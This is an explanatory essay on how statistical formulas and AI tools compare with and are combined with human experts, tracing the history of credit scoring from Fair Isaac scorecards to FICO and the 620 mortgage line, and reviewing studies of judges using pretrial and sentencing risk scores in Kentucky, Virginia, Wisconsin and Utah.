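A better version of the objection is that most studies give the expert facts that someone has already recorded, so they test the part of the job that people do worst. A good doctor notices a symptom that nobody had thought to write down. She gets little credit for this in these studies, and if the symptom is added to the formula, the formula gets the credit.

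Other critics argue that experts can hardly improve if they don't find out what became of their cases. Parole boards had particularly poor feedback. Burgess complained that newspapers reported the crimes of men on parole and never the successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, a sceptic of expert intuition, and Klein, an admirer, agreed that it deserves trust only where events follow patterns regular enough to learn and people have had the chance to learn them.

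An experiment that Dawes discusses suggests how much feedback could help. People estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness, and learned the right answer after each guess. Their guesses reached a correlation of 0.84 with the true values, compared with between 0.19 and 0.37 for the judges of patients and students. They did better partly because a fixed rule set the ellipses' values, and no such rule governs human lives. But simply adding up the three features with equal weights did better still, with a correlation of 0.97, although the true rule involved multiplying them.

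### A person with a machine

Most of these studies compare an expert with a formula, but in practice the expert usually sees the formula's answer before deciding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

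The result of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds could probably also tell when it had made a mistake, while those who could hardly recognize a fake review had no good way to decide when to trust the AI.

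A little arithmetic shows why a second opinion can hurt. Suppose a person and a machine each estimate a quantity, neither is biased, and their errors have the same variance, σ². If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

With ρ = 0.5 this is 0.75σ², so the average is more accurate than either of them alone. But suppose the machine's errors have a variance of 1, the person's have a variance of 4, and the two are unrelated. Their plain average then has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the machine alone. The person's estimate is still useful, since giving it a weight of one fifth would bring the variance down to 0.8, but she would have to know how little weight to give it.

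The experiments in that review date from 2020 to 2023. AI systems have improved greatly since then, but later studies of chatbots have found much the same difficulty. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors difficult cases to manage. Those who could use the chatbot scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual reference sources, but no better than the chatbot by itself.

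In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used a chatbot, and others looked things up however they liked. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the other group. Users often left out important details, and sometimes disregarded the right condition when the chatbot suggested it. Today's models are much stronger and may ask better questions, but that does not help users who ignore their answers.

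Dividing the work between AI and people may be more promising than having a person review every answer. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored half the women's mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. For the other half of the women, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI.

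This trial is far stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, because the radiologists were screening real patients and the researchers followed the women up. It shows that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it. The AI didn't decide alone in any group, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added.

Human experts seemed less likely to be outdone at forecasting world events, because every question is new and there are rarely records of similar past cases. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI bots. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap had been about as small that spring, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

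Two teams of nearly equal skill are also the most likely to gain from pooling their forecasts, provided they make different mistakes. Professionals and bots read much of the same news, so they may well make the same mistakes. Their nearly tied average scores don't measure how often that happens.

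## How did credit scores become hard for lenders and borrowers to refuse?

The Illinois parole board could use or ignore the violation rates it received. American lenders had the same freedom when they first bought scoring formulas in the late 1950s. By the early 2000s, they could hardly sell a mortgage to investors without a credit score, and a person with no score had trouble getting a credit card. The scores' accuracy explains part of this change, and the law, the software and the investors who bought the loans explain much of the rest.

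### Clerks, correspondents and the credit manager

In the 1840s, a New York wholesaler who sold goods on credit to a shopkeeper in Ohio had little idea whether the man would pay, and agencies began to sell information about such borrowers. NHPR's *Creditworthy* (2017), a radio feature on the historian Josh Lauer's book of the same name, describes clerks who kept handwritten notes and "correspondents" who reported on the character of local business owners. Businessmen on the East Coast set up the first bureaus to report on ordinary consumers late in the nineteenth century, according to Kiviat (2019). These bureaus gathered information from lenders, courts, newspapers and sometimes neighbours.

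Merchants gained the most, since someone who cheated one of them could no longer easily start over with another. The people in the files lost some control over their reputations. But a report alone didn't decide who got credit. Lauer told Marketplace (2017) that before credit scores, anyone who wanted a department-store account or a personal loan had to meet the credit manager in person.

A credit manager could listen to a borrower explain a missed payment, but he could also turn people away for bad reasons, and lenders disagreed about which reasons were bad. *What Lenders See* (2012), by the sociologist Martha Poon, reports that an advertising firm asked lenders about their policies in the early 1950s and found almost no agreement. Some lenders refused whole groups of people outright, a practice the trade called blackballing.

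### Points on a card

William Fair and Earl Isaac, who had worked on mathematical problems for the military and in universities, founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California in 1956. They wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders offering to build them a formula for choosing borrowers, and one replied. Poon's *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007) describes the printed card that this lender, a finance company based in St. Louis, received in 1958. A clerk asked the applicant questions, looked up each answer on the card, wrote down its number, and added up the numbers. The clerks had no calculators, so the formula could not involve multiplication. By 1960 Fair and Isaac had built a system for all 800 of the lender's offices.

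To make a scorecard, Fair Isaac's analysts visited loan offices and photographed old files. Women working at home turned the handwriting into codes for a few cents a file. The analysts had to decide what counted as a bad borrower, which could mean someone who had missed one payment, two in a year, or three months of payments. They then looked for answers that were more common among good borrowers than among bad ones. As with Burgess's parole records, the files showed results only for applicants who had received loans, so Fair Isaac estimated how the rejected applicants would have behaved.

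Each card worked for only one lender. A lender that phoned late payers politely might get a different response from one that sent stern letters, and a borrower paid in the middle of the month might cope better with one company's billing dates than another's. Poon argues that the card could leave out these differences and cover only the applicant because the lender using it had also made the loans it summarized. The same person could therefore be a good risk at one company and a poor one at another.

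Head offices gained the most from scorecards. An executive who wanted fewer losses could raise the cut-off score instead of urging hundreds of branch employees to be stricter. With a new scorecard, he could make the same number of loans with fewer defaults, or more loans at the same default rate. Branch staff lost the power to decide. Applicants who gave the same answers now got the same score whoever served them, but they had less chance of persuading staff to overlook a bad answer.

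### What twenty points mean

Fair Isaac commonly set its scales so that every 20 points doubled the odds of repayment. Take an invented scale on which a score of 600 means 30 good loans for every bad one. Then

odds = 30 × 2^((score − 600) / 20)

| Score | Good loans per bad loan | Bad loans in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 | 625 |
| 600 | 30 | 323 |
| 619 | 58 | 170 |
| 620 | 60 | 164 |
| 640 | 120 | 83 |

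On such a scale, adding points is the same as multiplying odds, so a clerk could do the calculation with a pencil. The retailer Montgomery Ward, an early customer of Fair Isaac, gave Congress the example of a lender where home owners held 90 per cent of the good accounts and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If an applicant owns her home, the lender multiplies her odds of being a good account by 90/20, or 4.5, which adds about 43 points. If she doesn't, the lender multiplies them by 10/80, or one eighth, which halves the odds three times and takes off 60 points. A real scorecard would give the question less weight, because home owners also tend to have steady jobs, and counting both in full would partly count the same advantage twice.

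The lender still has to choose a cut-off. Suppose it earns $100 on each good loan and loses $6,000 on each bad one. It breaks even at 60 good loans per bad one, the ratio expected at a score of 620, so it lends to people who score 620 or more. An applicant with 619 would cost it about $3.50 on average. Refusing her saves the lender that amount but denies her the whole loan, and she may have scored 619 only because a coder misread one line of her file.

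Any lender that refuses some applicants has to draw a line somewhere, and the vague line a credit manager drew was no kinder to them than an exact one. But the manager could take a second look at a borderline case, while a clerk with a scorecard saw only that the total was too low.

### How the law favoured formulas

Scorecards spread slowly at first. A custom scorecard cost about $32,000, and many credit managers trusted their own judgment more. Then Congress took up complaints from people lenders had turned down.

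The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from considering an applicant's sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Retired people had a particularly strong case for protection. Many stores had stopped taking personal cheques from anyone without a major credit card, so people who had paid cash all their lives now needed credit. One New Jersey man who was invited to apply for a card had $50,000 in securities, owned his apartment outright and owed $50 to a petrol company. The bank turned him down, apparently because he had retired.

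Fair Isaac and its customers fought the bans. Montgomery Ward argued that if age or marital status predicted repayment in its own records, a formula should count it. William Fair later told a Senate committee that if it wanted lenders to accept more women, it should say how many more, and the lenders would comply. Congress gave formulas no exemption, but the law probably did more to promote scoring than the salesmen had.

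One reason is Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act. It lets a lender count age directly only in an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit system, and even then the lender may not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. Such a system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from the recent past. The developer must use accepted statistical methods, and the lender must keep checking that the system still works. A loan officer who relies on judgment may consider age only where it bears on something else, such as how long the applicant's income will last.

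The other reason was fear of lawsuits. Congress had indicated that the "effects test" from employment law should apply to credit. Under this test, a practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others can be illegal even if nobody meant any harm, unless the lender shows that it is related to creditworthiness. A lender with a tested formula had figures to show a court, which lenders that relied on their managers' impressions usually lacked. In 1976 the American Bankers Association's magazine told banks with many consumer loans to start scoring "fast, and well".

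In 1974 the US Commission on Civil Rights said lenders should assess every applicant individually and not use statistical findings. But it also said they should apply their criteria consistently, which a formula does better than any credit manager. Poon thinks this demand for consistency helped scoring spread more than any official belief that formulas were fairer. A former Fair Isaac employee told her that the Act had been "a real benefit" to the firm.

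Lenders could still override a credit score, but doing so became risky. In 1997 a federal bank regulator announced that its examiners would pay particular attention to overrides. If a loan officer made an exception for a sympathetic customer, that decision might now become evidence against the bank.

### One score for every lender

For years Fair Isaac told lenders that its scorecards would save them money on credit reports, which cost two or three dollars each. Some applicants scored so well on their own answers that the lender didn't need a report. Around 1980 the firm reversed itself and started building scorecards from the reports alone. A bank could now score people who had never applied and mail credit card offers to those who scored well.

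Scorecards replaced rigid lists of conditions. Previously, a bank might reject everyone who failed any one of a dozen requirements, and so lose many people who would have repaid. With scorecards, lenders gained customers, and some people who would never have dared ask a bank for a credit card received an offer. But these people had no part in the assessment and often didn't know it had happened.

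The general-purpose FICO score followed in 1989. By 1991 Fair Isaac had arrangements with all three big national bureaus, which calculated the score from their own files and sold it to any lender. A small bank with no records of its own could use it without paying for a custom formula. The bureaus were reluctant, but according to Poon, Fair Isaac persuaded the largest banks to ask for the scores, and the banks told the bureaus they would take their business elsewhere if they couldn't get them. When one bureau tried to back out of the contract at the last minute, its clients forced it to return.

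The three bureaus held different data and needed three different formulas, but Fair Isaac scaled the results so that the same number meant the same risk at each. This made the scores easy to compare but also easy to misinterpret. The old scorecards had estimated how an applicant would do with one lender, whereas many lenders could use the new score for the same person. If one bureau gave a borrower 640 and another gave her 655, it looked as though one of them had measured her wrongly. Poon argues that people came to think of credit risk as something a borrower has, like height, although it also depends on what the lender does.

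The change left borrowers with fewer alternatives. If one store's credit manager disliked them, they could once try another store, where the manager had different opinions, but now both stores might buy the same score. By Poon's estimate, the FICO score covered about 75 per cent of the Americans eligible for consumer credit, and the rest were nearly invisible to lenders that relied on it.

Most people did not know the score existed until mortgage brokers began to blame it for refusals. California passed a law in 2000 that gave borrowers the right to learn their scores. Fair Isaac set up a website that sold people their own scores, hoping to avoid further regulation.

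### The 620 line

Mortgage lenders were late to adopt scores. Most followed the thick rulebooks of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and hold them or bundle them into securities. The rules left plenty of room for interpretation, so one lender's A-minus loan looked a lot like another's B. Brokers, who earned a commission on each loan, also compiled the credit reports and could "cleanse" them of entries they said were wrong.

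In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders about FICO scores, asking for only a basic review of applicants who scored above 660, a fuller one for those between 620 and 660, and particular caution below 620. It had found that borrowers below 620 were 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, explains that the company wanted a measure that brokers could not tamper with. Freddie Mac also put the score into the software that lenders used to assess loans. The software used other information too, and a score below 660 didn't mean automatic refusal.

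Fannie Mae adopted the same score cutoffs that October. People in the industry told Poon that it had little choice, because lenders had begun sending it the loans that Freddie Mac had already rejected. Once one large buyer uses a score to avoid bad loans, a buyer that ignores the score gets more of them, whether or not anyone thinks the score is especially good.

Standard & Poor's, which grades securities for investors, also helped spread the use of credit scores. It offered to check other firms' mortgage software, using FICO scores as a benchmark, and adopted guidelines similar to Freddie Mac's. In 1998 only half of prime mortgages (loans to borrowers with good records) and 30 per cent of the others had a score in their data files. By 2003 virtually all did. Bhide (2017) argues that US rules strongly encouraged lenders to rely on scores, and that this helps explain why so many more American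 than European loans became securities.

Investors could use the score to compare thousands of loans they would never see. Underwriters, the employees who had decided which loans to approve, lost much of their discretion, and brokers lost one of their tricks. Borrowers with low scores sometimes benefited too. Because the score sorted people into many grades of risk, a subprime lender could offer a more expensive loan to someone a bank would have refused.

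The 620 line lasted a long time. Fannie Mae removed its own 620 minimum for loans assessed by its software only in November 2025.

### Did lenders stop looking?

Scores of 619 and 621 indicate almost the same risk, so borrowers just above the 620 cutoff should default very slightly less often than those just below it. Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig tested this on subprime mortgages that lenders had sold to investors between 2001 and 2006, mainly loans for which borrowers gave little proof of income. There were roughly twice as many loans just above 620 as just below it, and the loans just above defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often.

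Keys and his colleagues concluded that lenders had been careless with borrowers above the line because they could easily sell those loans. Below it, lenders risked having to keep the loans, so they checked borrowers more thoroughly and rejected more of them. The borrowers they approved were better risks than their scores suggested.

Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman accepted that defaults jumped at 620 but disputed the reason. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had told lenders to look harder at people below the line, and lenders made this a general rule, even for loans they meant to keep. Bubb and Kaufman found the jump in defaults among those loans too, and in a part of the market where lenders were no more likely to sell a loan above 620 than below it. If they are right, the jump can't show that selling loans made lenders careless. Keys and his colleagues replied that in the market they had studied,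 loans with little proof of income, a score above 620 did make a loan easier to sell.

The dispute matters a great deal for regulating the sale of mortgages, but less for understanding how the score affected lenders' judgment, because both sides think that lenders examined people above the line less closely and that this explains the extra defaults.

Uday Rajan, working with Seru and Vig, asked what happens to a scoring formula when lenders stop checking for information the score leaves out. In an invented example, 80 of 100 applicants with a score of 620 have secure jobs and 20 are about to lose theirs. The score doesn't reflect this, but a loan officer can often find out by asking. The default rate will be 2.5 per cent for those with secure jobs and 30 per cent for the others.

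- **With interviews:** the officer turns away 15 of the 20. The lender makes 85 loans and can expect 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 defaults, or about 4 per cent.
- **Without interviews:** it makes all 100 loans and can expect 2 + 6 = 8 defaults, or 8 per cent.

A statistician who studied only the first set of loans would conclude that a score of 620 means a default rate of 4 per cent. That estimate would be accurate until the lender stopped asking questions, after which it would be off by half, even though the scores would look the same as before.

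Rajan, Seru and Vig studied subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006. They found that as lenders sold more of their loans, they increasingly based interest rates on the facts they reported to investors, such as credit scores, and ignored other information they could have gathered. Interest rates then predicted defaults less accurately. A model fitted to the early loans, when lenders sold fewer of them, predicted too few defaults among the later ones. Its errors were largest for borrowers for whom information outside the score would have been most useful. Falling house prices also caused many defaults, but they don't easily explain why the errors were largest for those borrowers.

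The studies comparing formulas with experts could hardly have detected this problem, because they mostly gave both a fixed set of cases. Here the formula had been accurate partly because of work by loan officers that nobody had recorded, and its success made the officers seem unnecessary.

### Stating the reasons

US law requires a lender to tell applicants why it refused them, or that they can ask for the reasons. Under Regulation B, it generally has 30 days to notify them after receiving a complete application. The reasons must be specific, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

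A formula has no reasons of its own, so the lender has to work some out. One method the commentary accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the cut-off is 620:

| Factor | Applicant | Average for those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 225 | 220 | +5 |
| Balances owed | 150 | 172 | −22 |
| Length of credit history | 115 | 121 | −6 |
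| Recent applications | 119 | 109 | +10 |
| Total | 609 | 622 | −13 |

The letter would say that her balances were too high and her credit history too short. She could then pay down a balance, or dispute the figure with the bureau if it was wrong. But the letter need not tell her that she was 11 points short, or how much she would have to repay to close the gap. A separate law entitles her to the score if the lender used one from a bureau.

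These duties remained in place after a major change to Regulation B in 2026. On April 22 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes the regulation, published a rule that removed the effects test, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide, does not list the duty to give reasons among the changes, and warns that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections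 in Regulation B* says the rule guts the enforcement of fair lending law.

For scoring, the loss of the effects test matters most. In the bureau's view, a formula no longer breaks the Act merely because it rejects one racial group far more often than another. The threat of claims based on the test had once pushed lenders towards formulas, but by the time the bureau withdrew the test, lenders had plenty of other reasons to keep using formulas.

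### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision.

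One way around Article 22 was to have one company produce the score and another make the decision. The SCHUFA ruling of 2023 closed much of that loophole by treating the score as the decision when the bank gives it a determining role. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the first time the court had interpreted Article 22. According to the law firm Michalsons, the test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. A bank that really treats the score as one consideration among several therefore stays outside the rule, and so does the agency that supplied the score.

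The CJEU said that such a score is prohibited in principle, and sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly provided an exception. Because exceptions are possible, the ruling did not ban credit scoring.

A second case dealt with what the agency must explain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as too low. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's summary of its ruling, says that the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it. The agency doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, but it must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The court suggested that it could do this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which an American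 refusal letter can leave out.

An agency can still claim trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did, but it can no longer decide for itself what to withhold. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the disputed information can go to a court or data protection authority, which examines it in closed proceedings and decides how much of it the customer needs to know.

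## What happens when officials receive a score they may ignore?

German banks almost always followed a low SCHUFA score. American judges also receive scores, often when deciding whether to release someone who has just been arrested until trial, but they frequently override them. *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), notes that most of these scores use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Many just add up points, as Burgess's parole table did.

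### A phone call in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) describes the version the state used from 2011 to 2013. After an arrest, a pretrial officer, who was a court employee, interviewed the defendant and worked through a list of yes-or-no questions. Most were about criminal history, such as whether the person had ever missed a court date or had another case pending. Others covered the current charge and whether the person had a verified address and a means of support. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

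Within 24 hours the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge might hear the risk level, but not the points behind it. The judge then had a few minutes to decide whether to set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail.

From 8 June 2011, a new law required this call to include the risk level. It also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

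About 90 per cent of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had released only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail before the law. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature was therefore asking judges to be much more lenient, as well as to sort defendants better. As with credit scores, the formula ranked people and someone else chose the cut-off.

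### What the judges did

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. The law took effect statewide on a single day, so she could look for a sudden break in the trend at that date. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months that followed. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

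The number of people who got out of jail changed much less. *Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society report by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, estimates that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by only 4, from 63 to 67 per cent. Many of the people who no longer had to post bail could presumably have paid it. The median judge released only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overrode the recommendation in nearly two-thirds of these cases.

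A break in the trend reflects everything that changed on that date, and the law, which ran to about 150 pages, made many changes. One required the police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which changed the mix of people who came before a judge, so Albright left those offences out. She also compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. If lenient decisions had risen by 17 points in the first group and by 1 point in the second, she would have attributed the 16-point difference to the law's recommendations.

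Albright examined whether the recommendation affected judges' decisions apart from the score. For defendants near the cut-off, it increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent, even though it only repeated the risk level, which by her estimate judges had already been using in about 80 per cent of cases.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame if a release went badly. Suppose a defendant has a 50 per cent chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail, and she counts jailing him as a loss of 2. Her expected loss from setting bail is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If she releases him, there is a 15 per cent chance that he will commit a crime or miss court, and she counts the blame for that as a loss of 10. Her expected loss from release is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so she sets bail. If the legislature has recommended release, it takes some of the blame. If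 that reduces the judge's loss from blame to 6, her expected loss from release falls to 0.15 × 6 = 0.9, and she releases him, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed. Albright's results fit this account, but she could not observe blame directly. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should do what the legislature asked.

Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones, according to a paper by Albright cited in Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). Geography may account for part of the racial gap in releases. Before the law, rural courts were about 8 percentage points more likely to detain a defendant than courts in cities and suburbs. That difference shrank and then reversed, partly because rural courts responded more to the law, according to Stevenson, quoted in *The Overstated Cost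 of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). Rural Kentucky is mostly white, so white defendants would have gained more even if every judge had been even-handed. A new formula would do little about judges who override it selectively, though *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky law journal's blog post, blames the tools for the disparities and suggests perhaps rebuilding the algorithm.

### Virginia's young offenders

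In the early 2000s Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many of the low-risk ones out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for a recommended alternative to jail or prison. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The scores therefore affected judges' decisions, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

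Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. Judges had shortened sentences for people with low scores and lengthened them for people with high scores. These effects cancelled out, so incarceration didn't fall. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although better sorting should have reduced it. Over time the judges appeared to use the scores less.

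One reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gave youth a lot of weight, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for young offenders would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, and their sentences by 53 per cent. The actual increases were 4 percentage points and 12 per cent.

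A researcher who judges sentences only by later crimes would count each lenient sentence for a 19-year-old with a high score as an error. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies made this mistake, and so overestimated both how badly judges predict and how much an algorithm could help. One well-known simulation had suggested that letting an algorithm decide pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing more people. Their objection is a good one, at least in sentencing, because a judge may know that a teenager is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment than a man of forty.

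Racial disparities also grew in the courts that used the scores most, partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. The published version of the study also tested what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations strictly. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* summarises the result as fewer people going to jail or prison, but slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for the young.

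Bail decisions provide better evidence of plain error. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises a study of judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, even though they had information it left out, such as a defendant's mental health. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge could not do worse merely by being stricter or more lenient. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

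### Judges who follow the score and judges who don't

Judges differ widely in how often they follow a score's recommendations, which an average doesn't show. In the RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15 per cent of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. A judge's age, area and previous occupation helped to predict how often they followed the recommendations, but half of the variation was unrelated to any characteristic the researchers could observe. Judges who departed from the score often did so because they gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the score did. The score already included criminal history, so these judges may have been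 counting it twice.

Judges who most often followed the score released more than three times as many defendants as those who least often followed it, yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the score more. This is the strongest American evidence for following the score, though it depends on the two groups of judges having been assigned similar defendants.

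Interviews help explain officials' behavior where the statistics can't. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings used the scores selectively. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, where courts began using a sentencing score in 2020. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the score, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked this one.

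Pruss attributes this to how the tool was designed and introduced, rather than to a fear of machines. Pennsylvania's legislature had ordered the tool in 2010, and the state's sentencing commission spent years trying to make it acceptable. The commission received more than 100 public statements, nearly all hostile, and removed the most controversial parts one at a time. An early version showed the judge a defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version showed a small box with the words "Additional Information" if the risk was low or high, and "NA" if it was in between. The box was supposed to prompt the judge to order a background report on the defendant, but each county already had its own habits about when to order one. Judges were also poorly informed about the tool.

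Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and she suspects that they knew more about such tools than most judges do. If so, the others probably used the score even less. The commission's own early analysis also found that the score had made no difference to sentences.

### Randomized trials

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized experiment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The formula uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new crime and one for the risk of missing court, and a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction adds its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation. The court official deciding on bail saw the scores and the recommendation in a random half of hearings, and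 nobody saw them in the rest.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials who saw the score moved a little towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, 45 per cent were released without paying bail when the official saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when the official did not. But new criminal charges were about as common with the score (28 per cent of cases) as without it (27 per cent), and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

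Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If that estimate is right, even a perfect score could have improved the outcome in only about one case in twenty.

A newer trial in four Utah counties has so far produced evidence mainly on how judges decide. Judges made the first decision from written files, without a hearing, and saw the score only for defendants assigned to the group with scores. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges demanded cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7 per cent of all cases without the score and 46.1 per cent of all cases with it. Since the formula recommended release for about two thirds of defendants, judges demanded cash from roughly 80 per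 cent of those defendants when they couldn't see the score and roughly 72 per cent when they could.

The Utah judges were not necessarily too harsh. Among defendants whom the formula would have released, those who had to post cash bail were later rearrested more often than the others (14.0 per cent against 9.8 per cent, in the group without scores). The judges may have noticed a real danger in the police officer's statement, or bail may have made rearrest more likely by keeping people in jail. The raw figures fit either explanation. Imai and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of risk scores in general. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but the judge also needs to know whether bail would change that behaviour.

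Judges are sometimes more lenient than the formula. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that in Dane County, when the two disagreed, the formula's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions.

Before-and-after studies can easily make a score look more effective than it was. When Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the same formula along with other changes, more people went home before trial, and there was no sign that new charges or missed court dates increased. But MDRC, the research organization that evaluated the policy, found that most of the change in release conditions happened at a step before anyone had completed the score report.

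### State v. Loomis

These studies suggest that judges give scores too little weight, if anything. The leading American court case arose from the fear that judges give them too much. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

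Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula its owner kept secret, that he had a right to a sentence based on his own case and not on statistics about other people, and that the tool wrongly took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. It reasoned that he could at least check the facts that went into the score, that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that the judge had other reasons for the same sentence.

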